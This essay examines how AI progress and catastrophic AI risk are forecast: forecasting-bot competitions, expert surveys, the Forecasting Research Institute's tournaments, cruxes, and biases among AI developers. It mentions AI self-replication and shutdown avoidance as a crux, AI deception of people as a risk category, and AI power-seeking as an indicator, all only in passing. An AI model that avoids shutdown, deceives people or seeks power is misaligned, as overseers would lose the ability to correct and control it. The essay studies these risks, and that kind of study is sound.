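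The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from those given to today's systems, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update more often. It also points out that systems can have access to the market price on market questions. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

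The second objection has some support. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasts of 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Copying the price is sensible where a good market exists, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody trades.

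Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares bots with its professional forecasters on new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of the best ten-bot team against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
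| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap between professionals and bots is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so adding more forecasts to the average did not help when most of them were poor.

These competitions use unresolved questions, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that many claims of human-level forecasting depend instead on questions that had already resolved, and that nobody has reliably reproduced such results on large sets of new questions.

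Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to forecasts about AI. ForecastBench draws heavily on economic, financial and conflict data, which have long histories and many comparable cases. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how much worse AI forecasters will do on less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the probability of another. Forecasts about AI policy often take that form, and they can't be scored if the first event never happens.

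## Estimates of catastrophic AI risk that cannot yet be scored

Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe, and there are no outcomes to show whose estimates are calibrated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports two extremes, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considering it effectively zero. Most groups' median estimates are well below 50%, but they vary with who answers and the exact question.

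### The main estimates

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
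| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general.

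The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a much larger group, conducted in autumn 2023. The survey received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI research venues, about 15% of those contacted. Many respondents got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

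| What is the probability of this outcome from... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction because the survey also covered disasters that leave people alive but permanently powerless.

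In 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030, its median expert gave 0.08% and 1%, respectively. Even the 10% estimate is below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022, although AI has since advanced faster than they expected. The most likely reason is that LEAP's experts come from a broader range of fields.

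*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher probabilities, but for a much lower threshold of harm. Its 272 experts, who answered in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. For "dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to deceive people or design weapons, the average was 21.5%. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is roughly 0.01% of humanity, a thousandth of the tournament's threshold.

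The response format may also have raised the figures. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and anyone who spread it evenly would have put 20% on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which together imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The other panel put the chance of a single type of risk above 16%, even though its period was slightly shorter and its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. That panel also counted intangible harms, which may explain some of the difference.

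### How the question changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Another is a war people fight with AI weapons. The probability of these outcomes from loss of control therefore can't be higher than their probability from AI in general. Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a median of 10% for the question about control, compared with 5% for the general question, and a gap as large as the one between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A specific cause may be easier to imagine than a general one. Some researchers may also have misread the question about control as asking what would happen *if* humans could not control AI.

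Wording had larger effects on forecasts of when AI will outperform people. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. The combined forecast for tasks was 17 years away when researchers named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for particular years. Grace and colleagues consider these effects evidence that even the average answer is not an accurate guide.

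The most extreme example comes from the tournament organisers' survey of college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, when they first saw examples of unlikely events and then gave odds. The organisers added the examples and switched to odds at the same time, so either change could account for most of the difference.

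It is unclear how much this affects experts. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, guessed that experts would be less affected because most had already formed a view, and that superforecasters would be too because they are more used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about following up the tournament, describes a more general difficulty with small probabilities. People usually treat them as zero but overestimate them when asked about them, so asking may itself raise the estimate.

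*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first of the three survey questions. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Who responded may explain some of the gap, since the audience had chosen to attend and probably included many people who were already worried. The comparison can't separate this effect from those of other differences: the question specified that AI progress would be unimpeded, people picked a range instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

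### Why outcomes can't settle the matter

Whether or not an AI catastrophe happens by 2100, the result will be compatible with almost any of the estimates above. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that they can be scored only if people survive, so the lowest forecast will always get the best score, however high the risk really was.

Even if the world could repeat the century many times, small probabilities would be hard to tell apart. Suppose one forecaster says the risk is 1% and another says it is 3%. To choose between them, we could watch *n* independent cases and reject the 1% figure if there were too many catastrophes. We want at most a 5% chance of rejecting it when it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the real risk is 3%. The standard approximation is

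n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 0.03. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The two square roots are 0.0995 and 0.1706, so

n = [(0.1637 + 0.1433) / 0.02]² ≈ 236

That is about 240 cases, in which we would expect 2.4 catastrophes if the risk is 1% and 7.2 if it is 3%. The approximation is slightly too low for such rare events, and an exact calculation gives about 260. With one case per century, 240 cases would take 24,000 years. Counting years instead of centuries wouldn't help, because the risk in each year would be about a hundredth as large.

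Larger disagreements between forecasts take fewer cases to settle. For example, 14 independent centuries without a catastrophe would be enough to reject a risk of 20% per century. But this century will provide only one outcome, and the next can't serve as a second trial of the same risk because AI will be a different technology by then.

### Months of debate

Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback and have few good proxies for the long-run outcome. Researchers have since looked for other ways to judge the estimates, starting with whether well-informed people come to agree.

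Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in a forecasting tournament barely changed either side's estimates, even though participants were rewarded for sharing persuasive arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast could not embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

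Some participants instead blamed the format, in which they had argued about dozens of questions at once, in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. A smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 offered better conditions for agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all domain experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

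The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small convergence came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

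The researchers had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. The fact that the gap persisted is more informative. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it.

The two groups also agreed that AI will probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Better forecasts of that milestone would therefore not have resolved the dispute. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI will go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

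Some of the disagreement was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. Someone who compared only the two groups' estimates for 2100 would conclude that the sceptics considered AI almost harmless.

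If the risk has a definite value, the persistent disagreement shows that at least one group is badly wrong about it, because the same evidence can't justify estimates of both 0.12% and 20%. Agreement wouldn't have shown that either group was right, just as two lawyers' predictions can be close together and still be inaccurate.

### Early indicators

The project also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. Each participant gave the probability that the event in question would happen, the risk if it did, and the risk if it didn't. These answers are consistent only if the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each case, equals the participant's current estimate of the risk.

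Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and an indicator that has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the indicator happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, which is consistent with the starting estimate because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. Even the higher figure would be far below the concerned group's estimates.

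One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair with one person from each group, the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects.

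Early indicators are useful because people commit in advance to what would change their minds. If the METR question resolves and someone doesn't change their estimate as promised, that is evidence of poor reasoning, even though nobody knows the true risk. But the conditional estimates cannot be checked. A sceptic who moves from 1% to the promised 3.37% has been consistent but may still be wrong by a factor of ten.

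### Predicting other people's answers

Organisers can instead ask forecasters to predict other participants' answers and reward them for accuracy, which can be checked immediately. If skilled forecasters' answers tend to be close to the truth, people who want to predict those answers well have a reason to think carefully about the truth.

In the tournament, those who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. Among the fifth of superforecasters who predicted best, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction was about 0.09%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. Good judges may consider the risk low, but the result could also arise if people assume that others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, people with low estimates would then predict the others' answers more accurately than people with high estimates, who would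 guess too high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts.

The method also rewards shared mistakes. Someone who knew that the whole group was too optimistic would still score best by predicting the group's optimistic answers.

Questions that ask experts to predict a panel's judgment are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as the probability that AI progress would be rapid. After criticism from a reader, the institute corrected it to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. These claims differ because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario and also certain that those panelists will be wrong.

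### Records on shorter questions

In the tournament's data, participants' accuracy on near-term questions doesn't help to choose between their long-term estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with participants' estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, and few of the questions were about AI. A real relationship could be hard to detect across such a narrow range of measured skill. Short-run accuracy and judgement about unprecedented events may also be largely separate skills.

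More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts on the speed of AI progress, but the 2023 project showed that people can agree about capabilities and still disagree about the danger by a factor of more than a hundred.

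### Whether governments should use the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. They describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, an astronomer can use the laws of physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, and a forecaster who can use neither method can offer a personal judgement. They argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are personal judgements, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory from which to calculate the risk.

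A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters earn their records on fairly common events, and that scoring can't reveal whether someone habitually overstates tiny risks. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a number based on an expert's intuition doesn't provide those. If the potential loss is large enough, even a minuscule probability can seem to justify almost any policy. They recommend measures that would do some good across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

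The claim that there are no similar events is open to dispute. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tries several sets of comparable cases and argues that they give a non-speculative reason for concern. But the starting estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines the sets. The participants in the 2023 project had the same difficulty. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that have died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Both observations are true, and a forecaster's estimate depends heavily on which one they start from.

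One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision has to rest on some estimate. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may be poor forecasters, but write that "while unreliable, educated guesses are what we must all rely on". An example shows when a wide range of guesses is good enough. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and that a safety measure would reduce the chance of it by a tenth. The measure is worth its cost if

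probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × $100 trillion > cost

A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 trillion in losses from a catastrophe is worthwhile if the probability of that catastrophe is above 0.01%. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 2.1% and its experts put it at 12%, both far above that threshold. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project similarly said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

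If the measure costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 10% to justify it. The experts' estimate meets that threshold but the superforecasters' does not, and their records don't show which to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for costly policies like this one. It would also apply to the cheap measure if the true risk were close to the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million, because the measure would then be worth less than $1 million.

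A government that won't name a probability, but accepts the other figures and rejects the $1 billion measure as too speculative, is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%. Stating that number would at least let critics challenge it. This argument applies less to the measures Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, which are meant to be worth having for other reasons, but a government still has to decide whether to go beyond them.

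Like the probability of catastrophe, the measure's effect on the risk is a guess, because no one has outcomes from which to estimate it. If the measure reduced the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the $1 billion version would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.1%, and the $1 trillion version could never be worthwhile.

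## Which legal findings carry over to AI forecasts

Starting from a base rate and averaging several people's estimates both improve legal forecasts, and they should also help with near-term questions about AI. The size of lawyers' errors is much less useful. Lawyers who were nearly certain of reaching their goals did so 70% of the time, but we can't infer from that how far to lower a confident forecast about AI, or whether to raise or lower a small probability of catastrophe.

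### What the two fields have in common

A legal finding is more likely to apply to AI forecasts if its cause is also present in AI forecasting. Role-induced bias seems to arise when people build a one-sided story out of complicated evidence, which an analyst at an AI company could do as easily as a law student. The Supreme Court's reversal rate is high because the justices tend to pick appeals they suspect the lower court got wrong, and AI forecasting has no equivalent of that selection.

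Legal and AI forecasting also differ in feedback, past cases and incentives. AI test scores provide feedback, as verdicts do, but forecasters have only a few years of scores to extrapolate from, while litigators can look up thousands of similar cases. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither feedback nor an agreed set of comparable events. Incentives also vary more in AI. A litigator has a client who wants to win, whereas an AI forecaster may work for a developer, a campaign group or a university, or work independently.

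Feedback is central to the account of when to trust experts that the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) give in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent much of his career exposing errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied professionals who are good at it, such as fire commanders who notice that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. Identifiable cues must have stable relationships with later events, which they call high validity, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

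Confidence can't replace these conditions, because people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Outcomes can also be uncertain even when validity is high. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands but reliably recognises a favourable bet. Litigation could be similar, and lawyers may fail to improve mainly because they get poor feedback.

Someone can also be an expert at one task but not at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and give the example of auditors, who are good at checking unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman thinks it helps explain overconfidence, because professionals gain confidence from plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and carry it over to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI researcher who has correctly forecast several test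 scores could easily carry that confidence over to forecasts of catastrophic risk.

### Experience

Whether AI forecasters improve with experience probably depends on whether anyone scores them. On near-term questions, they can write down a probability and compare it with the result a few months later, which few litigators do. Kahneman and Klein argued that long-term political forecasts are essentially impossible, citing Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But some people consistently forecast well over shorter periods. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament, and earlier research found that they stayed accurate over several years, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if their success had been luck.

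The lawyers' failure to improve is therefore a poor guide to people whose forecasts are regularly scored, but a better one to AI professionals who never record a forecast. It applies most clearly to forecasts of catastrophic risk, on which nobody has received feedback. Twenty years of work on AI safety is not evidence that someone's 10% estimate of catastrophic risk is calibrated, though it may be evidence of other useful knowledge, such as how AI systems fail. The experts in the 2022 tournament did forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters.

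### Confident forecasts and small risks

Both lawyers and people answering general-knowledge questions were most overconfident when they were most certain. This pattern is common enough that it probably affects forecasts of AI capabilities too. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk as "100%" sure that an AI system will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Anyone who makes many forecasts at 100% should expect some to fail, if only because the definition of success turns out to be ambiguous.

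Not all AI forecasters are overconfident, however. In the survey for 2025, 77% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. A sensible reader of a 95% forecast would check how often that person's earlier 95% forecasts came true, and be sceptical if there is no record. It would be a mistake to discount the forecast to 70% because litigators were overconfident.

A small probability of catastrophe is an extreme forecast too, since someone who puts the risk at 1% is 99% sure that the catastrophe won't happen. The lawyers in the lowest band were also too extreme. They gave themselves a 27% chance of success on average and succeeded 48% of the time. It is unclear whether that result could be used to correct a forecast of 1%.

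Two simple corrections use the odds of an event, p / (1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. One correction, a shift, adds the same amount to every forecast's log-odds. It suits people who consistently underrate an event. The other, a rescaling, multiplies the log-odds by a constant, and suits people whose forecasts are too far from 50% in both directions:

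Shift: corrected log-odds = stated log-odds + a

Rescaling: corrected log-odds = stated log-odds × b

A probability of 27% has log-odds of −0.995, and 48% has log-odds of −0.080. Either adding a = 0.915 to the first log-odds or multiplying them by b = 0.080 gives the second. The shift raises a probability of 1% (log-odds of −4.595) to 2.5% (−3.680), while the rescaling raises it to 41% (−0.370).

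| Stated probability | After the shift | After the rescaling | Lawyers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 96% | 54% | 70% |
| 27% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 41% | No data |
| 1 in a million | 2.5 in a million | 25% | No data |

Both corrections fit the lowest band perfectly, but neither fits the highest. Combining them to fit both bands turns a 1% forecast into about 25%. The two corrections and their combination match the lawyers equally well at 27%, yet their results at 1% differ by up to a factor of 16. The combined correction also turns a one-in-a-million forecast into 25%, which would be absurd for most unlikely events.

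The 48% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 65 lawyers, whose long-run success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 60%. Across that range, the shift raises 1% to between 1.5% and 4%, and the rescaling raises it to between 7% and 87%.

We can't tell from the lawyers' record whether the tournament experts' 3% forecast for extinction is too high or too low. A larger study of lawyers wouldn't help unless it included many forecasts near 1%. Even then, it would show how lawyers misjudge hopeless cases, which may have little to do with how anyone misjudges the chance of an AI catastrophe.

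### Which way forecasters lean

Litigators as a group overestimate their clients' chances of winning. AI forecasters have differing interests, which could bias their forecasts in different directions. A company seeking investment benefits from predictions of rapid progress, while a campaign group benefits from predictions of disaster. A company facing regulation, or a researcher whose approach has lost funding to language models, may benefit from dismissing both kinds of prediction.

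People's views about the speed of AI progress and its danger aren't always linked either. Gizmodo quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, far earlier than LEAP's median expert expects general AI. But AI insiders are not generally more worried than other people. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, describes the gap between an apprehensive public and optimistic insiders as "night and day".

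Employees of a single company may have reasons to lean different ways on different questions. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and therefore posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model. An employee who wanted the company to look safe would understate what the model could do. The same employee might overstate what future models will do, to encourage investors. The review doesn't show that anyone did either, but a general correction for "developer bias" would have to account for the direction of the bias on each question.

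We should expect forecasters' roles to bias AI forecasts, on both capabilities and catastrophe, but we can't assume that the bias always makes them too high or too low. Past forecasts were too low for AI test scores in 2021 and 2022, but too high on average for technology questions on forecasting platforms.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

A survey from August 2026 shows how hard it is to identify the effect of a role when people choose their own roles. Anthropic asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

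Differences in method probably explain little of the 52-point gap. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Counting them as people who did not expect a discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap. In a repeat survey in September, the public's figure was 44%.

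Anthropic's staff may have better information. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of other Americans. Sacher and colleagues also attribute the gap to different experiences of AI. They found no sign that the two groups had different theories of the labour market. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

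But the staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now, so better knowledge of today's systems probably doesn't explain the gap. Better information could still explain it if the staff know more about how quickly the systems are improving, or about models that Anthropic has not released.

Self-selection is another possible cause, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to work at an AI company. Before joining Anthropic, for example, Carlsmith led a team at a grant-making organisation that investigated a set of hypotheses nicknamed "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). An employee with that background might have predicted a Nobel-level discovery before seeing anything inside the company.

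Finally, working for an AI company may itself change people's forecasts. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes both true believers and people hoping to profit from the company's stock market listing. Either group might find rapid progress easier to believe. Spamann's experiment suggests roughly how large this effect could be. After 40 minutes in their roles, students on one side differed by 10 points from those playing justices in their yes-or-no predictions, and students on the other side differed by 20. An effect of that size would explain less than half of the gap in the survey. But the students' roles were brief and involved no shares, so the effect on employees could be much larger or zero.

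The outcome in 2030 won't show which explanation is right. If AI has made a Nobel-level discovery by then, the staff will have been right, but their forecast could have come from inside knowledge, prior conviction or loyalty that led them to the right answer by chance.

### A test with random roles

An experiment could separate the three explanations by assigning roles at random, as Spamann did. The organisers would recruit people who follow AI but don't work in it, and give everyone the same file of public evidence. They would randomly assign a third of the participants to write a briefing for an AI developer, a third to write one for a group campaigning for stricter regulation, and a third to write a neutral summary. A random half of each group would also get access close to an employee's, such as unpublished test results and a week working with the latest AI agents.

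Everyone would then give private probabilities for the same questions and receive a reward for accuracy. Comparing the briefing groups would show the effect of the role, and comparing people with and without the extra evidence would show the effect of information. To measure self-selection, the organisers could ask everyone at the start which briefing they would prefer to write. If people with the same role and evidence gave different forecasts depending on that preference, the difference would reflect views they already had.

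The experiment would need about 100 people in each briefing group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. It should include questions that resolve within a year, so that the organisers can also compare the groups' accuracy. For catastrophic risk, it could show only whether roles change people's estimates.

The 2022 tournament and the 2023 project on AI risk had a different purpose and grouped people by expertise or existing opinion, so the gaps between their groups could come from any of the three causes. Without random assignment, the best available check is to compare different professions' accuracy as questions resolve. LEAP's second wave, for example, included 57 people from industry, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers from policy think tanks. If the people from industry proved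 the most accurate, better information would become a more plausible explanation for their views.

### Forecasters who influence the outcome

Lawyers prepare the case and recommend settlements, so they influence the results they predict. This influence could make their forecasts more accurate, but it can also make the lawyers overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite research in which people were more overconfident about events they believed they could control, although later studies found this effect only for easy tasks.

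AI developers have at least as much influence over whether they meet their own goals as lawyers have over their cases. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find weaknesses in certain safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers in its reward programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of January 1, 2027 and reports "moderate confidence" of success. By its own assessment, Anthropic reached the goal on October 6, 2026. Setting this goal is very similar to a lawyer naming a minimum goal for a case. The company also kept the original wording, which prevents the faulty memory that made lawyers overstate their success. But "moderate confidence" isn't a number, so the company's calibration couldn't be measured from even a hundred such goals.

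Forecasters who influence an outcome can also look more skilful than they are. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who had frequent intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. A developer that predicts rapid progress and invests heavily to achieve it can be right for a similar reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to design their own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. If the prediction comes true, it will partly be because of Anthropic's own work, so it will be weak evidence that the company can forecast things it doesn't control.

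Predictions of catastrophe can have the opposite effect. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody acts, and a warning leads to precautions that reduce it to 2%. The catastrophe probably won't happen, and whoever gave the warning will seem to have exaggerated. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating how they assume people will respond, though a forecast that assumes no response can't be scored once people respond. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, worries about the reverse and calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold that belief have no reason to try to prevent doom.

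### Listing weaknesses and averaging

Listing reasons for failure reduced bias among students but not among litigators assessing their own cases, so it may help newcomers more than specialists on near-term AI questions. For teams, Kahneman and Klein recommend a stronger version called the premortem. Members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, spend two minutes writing down why, and then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. People produce more criticisms when they treat failure as certain, and hearing from the leader first may make it easier for others to voice doubts. Kahneman and Klein give no evidence that the premortem improves calibration, but it takes little time to try.

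There is less reason to expect that listing objections would improve forecasts of catastrophic risk. In the 2023 project, eight weeks of studying the other side's arguments barely changed anyone's estimates. Listing objections also tends to move extreme forecasts towards the middle, which helps if someone who says 0.1% is overconfident but makes the forecast worse if the true risk is 0.1%.

Averaging forecasts should help on near-term AI questions as it does in law, because independent errors partly cancel out in any subject. It would not have corrected the underestimates of AI progress in 2021 and 2022, though, because most forecasters shared them.

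For catastrophic risk, the result depends heavily on how one averages. The two groups in the 2023 project ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 10%. Another common method multiplies the two odds and takes the square root:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 correspond to a probability of 1.7%. Researchers have no outcomes to show which method works better for this sort of question, so choosing between 10% and 1.7% is itself a judgement about the risk. The result also depends on how many people from each side take part, which has nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

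### Base rates and simple models

Simple rules often match or beat experts in many fields besides law. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical methods such as formulas. The mechanical methods were better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. Their advantage is largest when the available cues are weak, because formulas use those cues more consistently than people do. In one experiment, a researcher fitted a separate formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

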